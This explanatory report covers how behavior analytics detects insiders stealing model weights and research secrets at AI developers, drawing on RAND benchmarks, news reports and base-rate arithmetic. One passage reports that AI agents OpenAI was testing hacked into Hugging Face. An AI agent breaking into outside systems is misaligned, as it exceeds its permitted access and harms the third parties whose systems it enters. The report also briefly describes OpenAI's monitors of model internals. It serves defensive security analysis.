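# User and entity behavior analytics against credentialed insiders at AI developers

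## What behavior analytics does and who counts as a credentialed insider

User and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) is security software that learns how each person and machine account in an organization normally behaves, called the baseline, and scores departures from it. "Entities" are things other than people whose activity leaves records: laptops, servers, applications, and service accounts (identities that software uses to log in). The research firm Gartner first defined the category in 2015, according to IBM's *What is user behavior analytics (UBA)?*, and UEBA grew out of older tools that tracked only people.

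Three years later, Gartner analysts Sadowski, Litan and colleagues (2018) reported in *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* that buyers most often wanted UEBA to catch malicious insiders and outside attackers working through somebody's account. They expected UEBA to disappear as a separate product by 2021 and continue as part of larger security suites. Microsoft Sentinel and Splunk Enterprise Security, two systems for collecting and searching security logs, both now include it.

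Companies that train large AI models are particularly interested in the first of those uses. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies the weight files has the model. Checkpoints, the copies engineers save during training, have much of the same value. Research secrets can be far smaller, since a method that took a team a year to find may fit on a page of notes. Staff need access to all of this to do their work.

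That access makes the problem hard because most access controls check only whether the person logging in owns the account and whether the account has permission to open the file. Passwords and hardware keys do the first check, and permission lists do the second. An employee with permission passes both checks whether she opens a checkpoint to test it or to steal it. An outsider who has her password and second factor passes them too. UEBA examines activity that these controls have already allowed.

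### From a log entry to an investigation

Suppose a researcher copies a checkpoint from shared storage to a cloud machine at eleven at night. The storage system records the account, time, device, file and number of bytes, and a collector gathers this record with others from across the company. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes how Sentinel builds profiles of users, hosts, IP addresses and applications from connected sources. It lists these sources as sign-ins by people and service accounts, changes to groups and roles, operations on cloud resources, and Windows security events. An action that appears in none of the connected logs cannot affect any score.

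The software next turns the record into features, which are measurable facts about it. Many of Microsoft's features are true-or-false values that show whether an action is new for the user, uncommon for her, uncommon among her peers, or new to the whole organization. Each feature has its own look-back period, which is 180 days for a first-time action, 10 days for an action uncommon for that user, and 7 days for a burst of similar operations. A task the researcher last did seven months ago therefore counts as new.

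Other features are quantities, and here the personal baseline can be as simple as a mean and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the daily values spread around the mean). Say that the researcher has read 40 gigabytes a day on average over the past month, with a standard deviation of 10. Today she reads 75. The usual score is

z = (today's value − mean) / standard deviation = (75 − 40) / 10 = 3.5

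so the day lies three and a half standard deviations above her normal. If daily volumes followed the bell-shaped normal curve, a harmless day would pass a threshold of 3 about once in 740 days. Real volumes tend to have many quiet days and a few enormous ones, and harmless days pass the threshold more often than that.

The same increase in reading produces a lower score for someone whose daily reading varies more, which matters a good deal for research staff. For example, if a colleague who evaluates large models reads an average of 400 gigabytes a day with a standard deviation of 150, his score is 2.0 on a day when he reads 700. He has read 300 gigabytes more than usual but looks less suspicious than she does with 35 more.

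The software also compares the researcher with a peer group, meaning accounts with similar roles or similar work, as well as with her own past activity. If her team averages 70 gigabytes a day with a standard deviation of 20, her 75 gigabytes score 0.25, which suggests that she has only begun doing what the rest of the team already does. Sentinel ranks each user's top 20 peers by shared security groups, mailing lists and other associations. It gives small groups more weight, since two people on a list of six have more in common than two people on the all-staff list. *The What and How of Evaluating UEBA Under the Hood* (Lin, 2022) argues for inferring peer groups from observed behavior rather than relying on fixed labels from the company directory. Lin is chief data scientist at Exabeam, a vendor, but the argument applies wherever people change projects faster than the directory is updated.

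These comparisons produce an anomaly score, a number that expresses how unusual an event, a day or a person is against the baseline. The same act can score high on one scale and low on another. Sentinel gives a single event a priority from 0 to 10 and a pattern of behavior over several events an anomaly score from 0 to 1. When a user performs an operation in Microsoft's cloud for the first time, the event gets a high priority because it is new, but the behavior gets a low anomaly score because people often do things there for the first time. Neither number measures guilt. Sadowski and colleagues point out that any software that learns from unlabeled activity alone can only separate normal from abnormal, so an analyst has to judge whether the activity is good or bad.

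One odd event seldom justifies an investigation, so products add up the evidence for each person. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, sets out a simple way of doing this, built for a simulated company. Every account carries a risk r between 0 and 1, and each new signal of weight w raises it:

r becomes 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

A signal's weight w is its score s, reduced according to how often its rule fires: w = s / (1 + f/10), where f is the number of times the rule fires per day. A signal with a score of 0.8 weighs 0.4 if its rule fires ten times a day and 0.1 if it fires seventy times. The system raises an alert when an account's risk reaches 0.7 and either two signals corroborate each other or one signal weighs at least 0.5. Suppose the researcher's late hour weighs 0.3, the new cloud machine 0.4 and the volume 0.4. Together they raise her risk to 0.3,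 then 0.58, then 0.75, which triggers an alert, although none of the three would have been enough alone.

Risk in this scheme also halves every six hours, which stops old, minor signals from accumulating. The drawback is that if the same three signals arrive one at a time on three successive evenings, each shrinks to a sixteenth of its size before the next arrives, and the risk never rises above about 0.42.

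The alert now goes into a queue. The number of alerts that investigators can work through in a day is the alert budget. An analyst who opens the case looks at the raw logs behind the score, a step that Splunk builds into its product, and then at facts that the logs may not contain. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), an account by Google engineers of the company's own detection system, describes what an analyst needs to know to assess why somebody viewed a sensitive file: the person's role, team and projects, and whether they or their team have worked with the team that owns the file. In the case of the researcher with the checkpoint, the analyst might settle the matter in a minute by messaging her manager. The analyst then closes the alert or escalates it. Some products feed the verdict back into the model, and Splunk lets analysts exclude behavior they know to be safe.

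### Counting hits and false alarms

Four counts describe how well a detector performs. The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 user-days, where a user-day is one account's activity on one day. The numbers make theft much more common than at any real company so that the fractions are easy to read.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Theft | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless activity | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
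| Total | 115 | 9,885 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real incidents that raise an alert, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless activity that raises an alert, here 100 of 9,980, or about 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real incidents, here 15 of 115, or 13%. A detector with a false positive rate of about 1% can therefore still be wrong in about seven of every eight alerts.

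False positive rates and recall figures need a stated unit, such as the event, the user-day or the attack. If an account produces 1,000 log events a day and a detector wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand, the false positive rate is 0.1% per event. It is about 63% per user-day if the errors are independent, because that is the chance of at least one false flag among 1,000 events. Recall also depends on the unit. A detector that alerts on only one day of a five-day theft has 20% recall by user-day and 100% by attack. Canale therefore counts recall per attack and precision per alert, and keeps them separate.

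### Fixed rules and content inspection

UEBA usually runs beside two older methods, one of which is the fixed rule, written in advance. In Canale's scheme, the simplest rules are signatures, which match each event against a list of known bad patterns without using earlier events. Correlation rules combine events with reference tables and counts over a period. A correlation rule might alert when an engineer uses emergency access without being on the on-call schedule. Unlike either kind of rule, a behavior baseline doesn't require anyone to specify the bad pattern. The software flags a new pairing, such as a person's first access to a particular storage bucket, or a volume far from the mean.

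Kantchelian and colleagues say that well-tuned rules have excellent precision and recall against the behavior they target, but that attackers' methods, internal systems and access permissions all change too quickly for anyone to keep rules written for every route. They also criticize baselines that measure only volume, like the gigabyte example above. Such a baseline can catch bulk copying of large files, such as an AI developer's model weights, though usually after the event. It misses the theft of one important document, such as a page of notes on a training method, because copying it moves almost no data. Detecting that kind of theft requires judging whether the person had any reason to open the page.

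The second older method is data loss prevention (DLP), which inspects the content of what people send or store, whereas UEBA examines how their accounts behave. In Microsoft's version, an administrator writes policies that identify, monitor and automatically protect sensitive items such as credit card numbers, health records and proprietary data, using techniques that include keywords and regular expressions (formal descriptions of text patterns). A file of weights contains no phrase for a keyword policy to find, so DLP has to recognize it by its label, file type or size, and a thief may be able to alter the first two. But a DLP policy can block a transfer without any data on the sender's habits. Sadowski and colleagues found vendors combining DLP with UEBA, using anomaly scores to prioritize the DLP alerts that analysts read.

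### Three kinds of credentialed insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as any person who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes the threat as such a person using that access "wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm. This includes careless staff, people who make honest mistakes, contractors, and employees who collude with outsiders. The harm can also extend well beyond data. Infosecurity Magazine reported that when CISA revised its guide for insider threat programs in September 2026, its aims included preventing violence and saving lives.

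For the theft of weights and research secrets, the relevant group is narrower and slightly different, consisting of everyone who acts through valid access. There are three kinds. A rogue employee deliberately takes the material using their own account. A deceived employee means the company no harm, but an outsider tricks them into opening, sending or running something. An outsider using a stolen account is not an insider by CISA's definition, but appears in the logs under an employee's name.

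*A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, by Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo, calls the rogue employee a traitor and the user of a stolen identity a masquerader. The masquerader has the victim's credentials but is unlikely to know the victim's habits, so he will probably act out of character. The survey compares him to a credit card thief, who has the card number but does not know what the owner usually buys, how often, or from whom. Card companies built early warning systems on that observation, and much of the later research on computer accounts followed them. A traitor knows the systems he uses and probably the security policies too, and he "may exhibit normal behavior and still perpetrate malicious acts."

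The standard test data for that research show how far it leaned toward stolen accounts. Schonlau and colleagues collected 15,000 Unix commands from each of 70 users, chose 50 users as victims, and spliced blocks of 100 commands from the other 20 into the victims' records. Ben Salem and colleagues tabulate the results of eleven detection methods on these data. The methods raised false alarms on 1.3% to 7.7% of harmless blocks and missed 24% to 66% of the planted ones. The results bear only on stolen accounts, because someone other than the account's owner typed every planted block and the data contain no employee who turned against his employer.

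A deceived employee falls somewhere in between. She works from her own laptop at her usual hours, but the one act that the outsider talked her into may stand out. Lin cites a mixed case, the hacking group Lapsus$, which bought credentials from employees. The sellers were willing insiders, but UEBA measures the activity on an account, and that activity was a stranger's.

Google's engineers are more optimistic about detecting rogue employees than Ben Salem and colleagues are. Their threat model assumes that rogue and compromised accounts both behave in ways untypical of an employee with the same role and access, for instance by searching company documents for trade secrets. Whether that is true depends on what the thief wants. An employee who wants another team's plans has to search for them, which leaves unusual records, but one who wants the files he opens every working day doesn't need to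 search and so leaves no such records.

In 2018, Gartner's analysts wrote that profiling was "still not sufficiently proven" for privileged users, developers and knowledgeable insiders, whose work can be so irregular that a baseline means little. They advised customers to write their own rules for these users. They also warned that if a user is already stealing when profiling begins, the baseline will include the theft. The products have changed considerably since then, but the researchers and engineers who work with model weights are still developers with privileged access.

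## How AI developers' staff handle model weights, and what the developers disclose about monitoring

Whether UEBA can detect a theft of model weights depends on what staff normally do with weights. The US research organization RAND (2024) gives a detailed public account, based on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at companies building the most capable models. *Securing AI Model Weights* distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research on large trained models, the company's own use of its models, service to the public, and installations that another organization runs for itself.

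### Who opens the weight files, and why

During training, software reloads the latest checkpoint if a machine fails and the run has to restart. Engineers start and repair the runs, but service accounts do most of the reading and writing of checkpoints. Software also loads the files of a finished model onto many machines to serve customers, and few people need to open them by hand. If another organization runs the model on its own machines, it also holds the logs, and the developer can analyze only what that customer agrees to send.

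Research access to weights is less regular. An evaluation team loads a checkpoint to test what the model can do, and may test several checkpoints from one run to see how a skill develops. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, for example to make it better at following instructions. A typical fine-tuning job reads the whole checkpoint and writes a new one that may be worth as much as the original. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn how it produces its answers. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability and debugging gives its users full access to the weights.

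These jobs need quite different levels of access. An evaluator can often work from the model's answers, or from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and could get both without permission to read the weights file. According to RAND, most uses of weights don't require flexible read access to the full set.

Researchers may copy weights to a separate server to work with them. RAND's benchmark for a moderately protected company allows for several untracked copies on the internal network if the company either blocks or regularly searches for copies that break its security rules. At such a company, copying a checkpoint to another machine is ordinary behavior, and UEBA will correctly learn to treat it that way.

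### Two copies of the same checkpoint

Suppose two researchers on the same fine-tuning team each copy the same checkpoint on a Tuesday afternoon, one to prepare an experiment and the other to begin a theft. The table shows what an invented company's records might contain about each of them.

| Record | Copy for fine-tuning | First step of a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Own account, hardware key, company laptop | Own account, hardware key, company laptop |
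| Permission | Member of the fine-tuning group | Member of the fine-tuning group |
| Time | Tuesday, 14:10 | Tuesday, 14:25 |
| File | Checkpoint of the newest model | Checkpoint of the newest model |
| Volume | 1 terabyte | 1 terabyte |
| First time this user has opened the file | Yes | Yes |
| Destination | The team's storage on the research cluster | A server with no registered project |
| Linked job | Fine-tuning job starts at 15:00 and reads this copy | None |
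| Approval | Manager approved a request that morning | None |
| Number of copies | One, deleted on Friday | Two, one still present a month later |

The two researchers' activity trails are effectively the same from the sign-in to the first-time flag. If both read an average of 400 gigabytes a day with a standard deviation of 300, reading 1,000 gigabytes in a day gives each a volume score of (1,000 − 400) / 300 = 2.0. Both are opening a file for the first time, but so is everyone else on the team in the week a new checkpoint appears, so comparing them with their peers makes both look more normal. Google's Facade system relies on the assumption that a rogue employee's actions are atypical for the role, and up to this point the thief has done nothing atypical.

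The differences are in the destination, the linked job, the approval and the number of copies. Storage logs usually show the destination, but the other facts tend to be in other systems. The job scheduler, which allots computing time, records which jobs ran and what they read, and a ticketing system holds approvals. Counting copies requires an up-to-date inventory, and a renamed or converted file is easy to miss. A UEBA product connected only to sign-ins and storage would therefore give the two researchers nearly the same score, however good its statistics were.

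Even when all the records are combined, each difference has innocent explanations. A researcher may use any server with room because the cluster's storage is full. Her job may wait two days for computing time, or she may be debugging by hand, with no scheduled job. People also forget to delete copies. If staff make 40 copies a day and one in ten has no linked job by evening, a rule that flags unlinked copies produces four alerts a day, or 1,000 in a working year of 250 days, even if nobody has stolen anything.

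Theft is harder to detect when the thief's assignment is to fine-tune the model. His copy of the weights is then approved and goes to the proper destination, so it differs from a colleague's only in what he intends to do with it. The first useful evidence comes later, when data leaves the machines meant for the work. At that stage, a cap on outgoing bandwidth can slow the theft without requiring a baseline of normal behavior.

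An outsider who signs in to a stolen account from his own machine leaves a less convincing trail, because the device, the location and perhaps the hour will be new. If he controls the employee's laptop, those records match the employee's usual ones, and only his search for the weights may look out of character. A deceived employee might leave either trail. If an outsider persuades her that a partner team needs the checkpoint, she may even file an honest request for approval, and the manager who reads it is better placed than the software to notice that the team doesn't exist.

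### Reducing the number of people with access

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL2, which tolerates untracked copies of the weights, should stop most hackers who make a moderate effort. It allows the whole relevant development team access and leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. Protection against employees begins at SL3, and much of it involves removing access.

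At SL3, weights sit in a small number of centrally managed places and researchers can't simply make another copy. Copying the full weights requires approval each time from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Even authorized users lose direct read access and work in one of three ways:

- They call functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For fine-tuning, one function could run data forward through the model and return the results from its final layer, while another carries gradients (the signals that training uses to correct a model) backward. RAND warns that a function returning a single weight would not qualify, because a user could call it until she had them all.
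- They run any code they like in an environment that limits total output.
- They work freely on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may carry electronic storage in or out.

RAND would also let at most 100 people run arbitrary code under an output limit, at most 50 work on an isolated network with direct access to the weights, and at most 20 copy them. Staff would have to renew their permissions periodically, and two people would have to approve changes to sensitive code.

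These restrictions make suspicious copies much easier to detect. In the invented company, which made 40 copies a day, unlinked copies were too common to investigate. If 20 people can make copies and each copy needs an executive's agreement, there might be two or three a week, each with a matching approval on file. A copy without one warrants a phone call the same hour, but a fixed rule is enough to find it. UEBA is still needed to judge whether approved people are using their access in an unusual way, and a small group makes that harder. The 20 might include a storage engineer, the head of a training run and someone who sets up data centers, and their work has too little in common to give a useful peer average.

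The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to something like the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that narrower interfaces reduce the conflict, because people can keep using a model after they lose the ability to read its weights file. This argument is fairly convincing for evaluation but less so for interpretability, where, as RAND acknowledges, much of the software now in use fits none of the three arrangements. Interpretability researchers might have to work in the isolated room, which RAND describes as promising for flexible work but more expensive and harder to scale.

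RAND based its benchmarks on repeated consultation with experts, not on tests of the controls, so it has not shown that the line between safe and unsafe falls between 20 and 40 people. Only two of the 32 interviewees specialized in insider threats. RAND offers the levels as a rough calibration and expects to correct them over time.

### Where anomaly detection fits in RAND's scheme

At SL1, the company records which account opened the weights and when. At SL2, it records every sensitive interaction in a store that accepts new entries but no edits. SL3 adds anomaly detection on access to the weights and manual review of a sample of interactions. RAND's examples of what to detect include large increases in throughput, changes in traffic patterns, long connection times and a jump in the number of connections. Most of these describe traffic to and from the systems that hold the weights rather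 than a particular employee's habits. They are better suited to detecting bulk extraction than a copy that resembles the ones other employees make.

SL4, which RAND designed with state-sponsored groups in mind, has a much stricter monitoring requirement. Every communication with the protected systems must match one of a small set of well-understood uses, and anything else raises an alert. Staff then either add the new activity to the permitted set or treat it as a breach. An action that people perform every day still raises an alert if nobody can explain it, whereas UEBA would score it as normal. The drawback is that somebody has to explain every activity, and RAND accepts that a company may not manage this for all its systems. The requirement would be unworkable on a research cluster where people run new experiments every week, and becomes realistic only after the company has reduced the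 ways of reaching the weights to a few.

Several of RAND's other measures against insiders don't depend on a baseline either. At SL3 it recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. It also recommends making staff aware that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, hoping to deter some of them. RAND suggests honeypots too, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has permission to use. No legitimate job should read that file, so any access deserves attention. However, RAND notes that many experts believe honeypots are ineffective.

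The insider program also relies on colleagues. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed worrying or changed behavior before the arrest. The figure covers only thieves who were caught, and people who notice something may not report it. Still, a colleague may know about a grievance, a sudden debt or a secret job offer, none of which would appear in a storage log.

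### Research secrets in shared code and chat

RAND researchers later applied the same approach to research secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which examines the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who stole these techniques could save years of work without accessing any model weights.

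A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but it cannot do the same with ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that ideas exist in code on developers' own machines, in documents and chat messages, and in people's heads. They identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain them. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence methods, such as cultivating an employee, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. Employees can also reveal ideas unintentionally in conversation and at conferences, where UEBA has no record of what they say.

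Their main recommendation is compartmentalization, which means dividing information, people and systems so that fewer employees know the whole of anything. Formal data classification and insider-threat programs begin at the third of their five levels. Compartmentalization would also help UEBA detect unusual access. An engineer opening another team's design notes stands out if those notes are restricted, but not if the whole company reads them every day. At the two highest levels, the measures can extend to researchers' travel and communication, and the authors expect protecting ideas to hurt research productivity more than protecting weights would.

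In November 2026, Reuters reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that anybody with access to OpenAI's code could see the details behind many of its projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Reuters cited five people familiar with the company's practices. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, or "monorepo." The same people said that it had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub (a service for storing code) and Slack (a workplace chat service). The repository's size may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material.

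OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, including the weights. Both accounts can be true, because the first account concerns how widely staff could read code, while OpenAI's reply concerns where it keeps its most valuable material. An employee might learn a good deal about how several projects work without having access to any model weights.

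Broad access of this kind weakens a behavior baseline in two ways. If staff routinely read outside their own projects, wide reading is normal and does not raise anyone's score. If an engineer downloads a large part of the repository to her laptop, the server may record a single download but not which files she opens afterward. RAND's SL3 benchmark suggests web access to code in place of local copies as a way to avoid permanent access. Web access would also let the server record each page that a person opens.

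The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July three of its researchers, with the help of an Anthropic model, broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some of the company's internal systems, including its monorepo. OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. The intrusion was a natural test of UEBA because outsiders were using employees' accounts, but the Reuters article doesn't establish whether any monitoring system flagged it before the researchers reported it.

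In October, Cathedral Systems, a security startup, made a similar claim about Anthropic, saying it had hacked into the company and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. An Anthropic spokesperson described the data more modestly, as including business contact information and basic user account records.

### What OpenAI discloses about watching its own staff

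OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article that Mint republished in October 2026, that OpenAI has a security team with experience in insider risk.

The same article covers training far more than monitoring. People familiar with OpenAI's sessions described warnings about strangers who offer money, listen in cafes or attempt seduction. In one scenario, a spy brings a child to a playground to befriend an employee. Staff also learn to wipe whiteboards and to leave clothing with the company's logo at home. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. This training is sensible protection against deception, though it would do little to stop an employee who has already decided to steal. It also guards against leaks that access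 logs miss. Those logs would also miss the recording device that prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding in a conference room.

The Journal's reporters also describe companies that have quickly added thousands of employees, in an industry where people often move between rivals. New staff are hard for UEBA to assess because they have no history to compare their behavior against. With the 180-day look-back that Microsoft uses for first-time actions, most of what a researcher does in the first six months counts as new. An analyst can lower the weight of those signals for recent hires, but the company then monitors them less closely than other staff, despite knowing less about them.

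OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes security changes the company made after AI agents it was testing hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Two of these changes affect employees. OpenAI reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force when nobody is using them, and it is improving how it collects and monitors security logs. Fewer standing privileges should mean more requests for temporary access, and each request leaves a record that can be compared with later activity, like the approval in the table above.

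The monitoring that OpenAI describes in detail applies to its models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The company estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

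That post and the replies that Reuters reported contain no comparable figures for staff, such as a detection rate or false positive rate for employees' access to weights, or the number of alerts that investigators handle in a day. The model monitoring has a stated speed and cost but no stated accuracy. An outsider can therefore learn that OpenAI takes the insider threat seriously and is improving its logs, but not whether its monitoring would detect the thief in the table. A developer has good reason to keep thresholds and log sources secret, because a thief could use them. It would give away much less by publishing how many simulated thefts it ran in a year and how many raised an alert.

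On November 2, 2026, OpenAI said that it was planning another internal security sprint with Cathedral, the startup that had claimed the Anthropic intrusion days earlier. Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defenses. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*, in the previous sprint OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to find and fix vulnerabilities, and it is now raising its rewards for reports of critical flaws more than fourfold.

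Testing of this kind can help close weaknesses that let outsiders take over employees' accounts. It measures how well a developer detects insiders only if the testers start with valid access and someone counts how often they are noticed. RAND recommends the first of these conditions at SL3, where an outside team receives employee credentials to test insider threats.

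## The arithmetic of false alarms when theft is rare

Testers who start with valid employee access can measure a detector's recall but not its precision, because precision also depends on the base rate, which is how often anyone steals. When the base rate is very low, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, and overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the point to computer security. It begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it flags 9,999 who are healthy. Someone with a positive result therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill.

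He then imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records. The base rate b is therefore 20 in a million, or 0.00002. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after observing evidence of it, then gives the precision of an alarm:

precision = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

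If the detector catches every intrusion and its false positive rate is 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% are real. Recall matters much less. At the lower false positive rate, 58% of alarms are still real when recall drops from 100% to 70%. Axelsson concluded that the main limit on a detector is its ability to suppress false alarms.

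He called his frequencies subjective, and two attempted intrusions a day is far more than any company would expect from its own staff. But the formula works for any frequencies. The few anomaly detectors with published results at the time had false positive rates at least ten times higher than his example required. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the best published rates had improved by only about a factor of ten since then, while data volumes had grown by more.

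### One thief among 2,000 employees

Analysts have to assume a base rate for insiders. *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools* (Greitzer and Ferryman, 2013) used 0.05% and 0.01% of a workforce as plausible shares of people who deserve investigation. In a company where 2,000 people have access to valuable material, 0.05% of them is one person.

Suppose these 2,000 people each work 250 days a year, or 500,000 user-days in total, and one of them is a thief who is active on 20 days. The table shows what three versions of a detector would produce in that year.

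| Detector | Recall per user-day | False positive rate per user-day | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose threshold | 80% | 1% | 16 | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| Better detector | 80% | 0.01% | 16 | 50 | 24% |
| Strict threshold, recall lost | 5% | 0.01% | 1 | 50 | 2% |

With the loose threshold, investigators receive about 20 alerts every working day, and roughly one in 300 is real. Cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold raises precision to 24%, but only if recall stays at 80%. That requires a detector better at separating theft from ordinary work. Raising the threshold on the existing detector removes true alerts along with false ones, and it may remove most of the true ones if the thief's days look much like other people's busy days. In the last row, investigators receive only about one alert a week, but the detector misses 19 of the 20 days of theft.

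The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a similar example for screening staff at US national security agencies. It assumes 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a lie detector more accurate than any real one. If the threshold is set to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail the test, and precision is 0.5%. Changing the threshold so that only 39 loyal employees fail raises precision to about 5%, but eight of the ten spies then pass.

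The base rate affects the number of false positives per true one far more than the test's accuracy does. According to *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the same report, raising accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 on the Council's scale cuts the number of false positives per spy to about a third when the test catches half of the spies. The National Research Council calculates that the number of false positives per true one is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is a serious risk than when one in two is. A test that works tolerably on a few suspects can therefore fail when used to screen a whole workforce.

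A low base rate also means that a day without an alert is weak evidence of innocence. The chance that a random user-day involves theft is 1 in 25,000 before anyone checks the detector. It falls to about 1 in 124,000 if the loose detector raises no alert, but only to about 1 in 26,000 if the strict one raises none, so a year without alerts from the strict detector should not reassure anyone.

### How much an alert changes the odds

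Bayes' rule has a second form that makes it easier to see how much an alert contributes:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of theft before the alert, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the chance of an alert during theft divided by its chance during harmless work, which is recall divided by the false positive rate. In the example, the prior odds are about 1 to 25,000. The loose detector's ratio is 80% / 1% = 80, so an alert raises the odds to about 1 to 312. The better detector's ratio is 8,000, which raises them to about 1 to 3. The ratio would have to be 25,000 for an alert to be as likely true as false.

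The same calculation applies to a single act, such as copying a checkpoint. Suppose the thief copies one on every day of the theft. If he works in accounting, where staff do this on one harmless day in 10,000, the ratio is 10,000 and the copy deserves immediate attention. If he is on a fine-tuning team that copies checkpoints on 60% of working days, the ratio is about 1.7 (1 / 0.6), and on a team that copies them on 95% of days, it is 1.05.

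These ratios are upper limits, because no act can be more than 100% likely during a theft. Better statistics can't raise them, because the denominator depends on how people do their jobs. Greitzer and Ferryman list the large overlap between normal and malicious behavior among the difficulties of evaluating insider threat tools. The company can raise the ratio by changing the work so that fewer people need to copy weights, as RAND proposes, or by recording a different fact, such as whether the copy went to an approved server.

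A careful thief can push the likelihood ratio for a large transfer below 1 by keeping most of his transfers small. If large transfers occur on 2% of ordinary days but only 1% of the days he is active, the ratio is 0.5, and a large transfer is slight evidence against theft.

### Combining several signals

If two signals are independent, meaning that one is no more likely on days when the other appears, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose the company runs two detectors, each with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and investigates only when both raise an alert. If the detectors were independent, their combined recall would be 64% and their combined false positive rate 0.01%. Over the year, they would produce about 13 true alerts and 50 false ones, a precision of 20%. Together they would do nearly as well as the much better single detector in the table.

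Real signals often have a common cause. A researcher facing a deadline may work late, read more data than usual and start using extra machines on the same day. Suppose the second detector flags 30% of the harmless days that the first one flags, instead of the 1% expected if the two were independent. The combined false positive rate is then 0.3%, which means 1,500 false alerts and a precision of 0.8%. The second signal multiplies the odds of theft by only 2.7, compared with 80 for an independent signal.

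Calculations that assume independence are therefore likely to be too optimistic. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) makes this assumption in its method for combining two detectors. Canale's formula for adding up an account's risk has no term for overlap between signals, so it would count the late hour, the new machine and the large volume as three separate pieces of evidence even if one deadline explained them all.

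In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested combined signals on eight sets of security alerts from one company network and four test networks. They scored each alert on its severity, its rarity, how irregularly it occurred, how many other alerts affected the same user or machine, and how many different rules had produced them. Counting different rules deals with one common form of dependence between alerts, because a misconfigured program can set off the same rule hundreds of times.

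The combined score reached an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking is useful when analysts can review only a few alerts, because they can start at the top of the list and stop when their time runs out.

However, a good ranking can still leave precision very low. The National Research Council's hypothetical lie detector has an accuracy of 0.90 on the same scale, yet at the sensitive threshold it flags about 200 loyal employees for every spy. The attacks that Uetz and colleagues studied set off detection rules, but a researcher copying files she has permission to copy may not set off any, leaving no alert to rank.

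### Events, days and people

Axelsson's target of one false alarm in 100,000 events can create the same workload as the loose detector's 1% of user-days, even though the rate is a thousand times lower. If each of the 2,000 employees generates 1,000 events a day, the company records 500 million events a year, and Axelsson's rate produces 5,000 false alerts.

Erbacher gives an extreme example based on packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. One organization received about 120 million packets an hour. A false positive rate of 0.37% would produce some 443,000 false alerts an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, the organization would need about 37,000 analysts on each shift. The staffing figure is unrealistic because no security team would review packets one at a time, but it shows that a false positive rate means little without knowing how many items it applies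 to.

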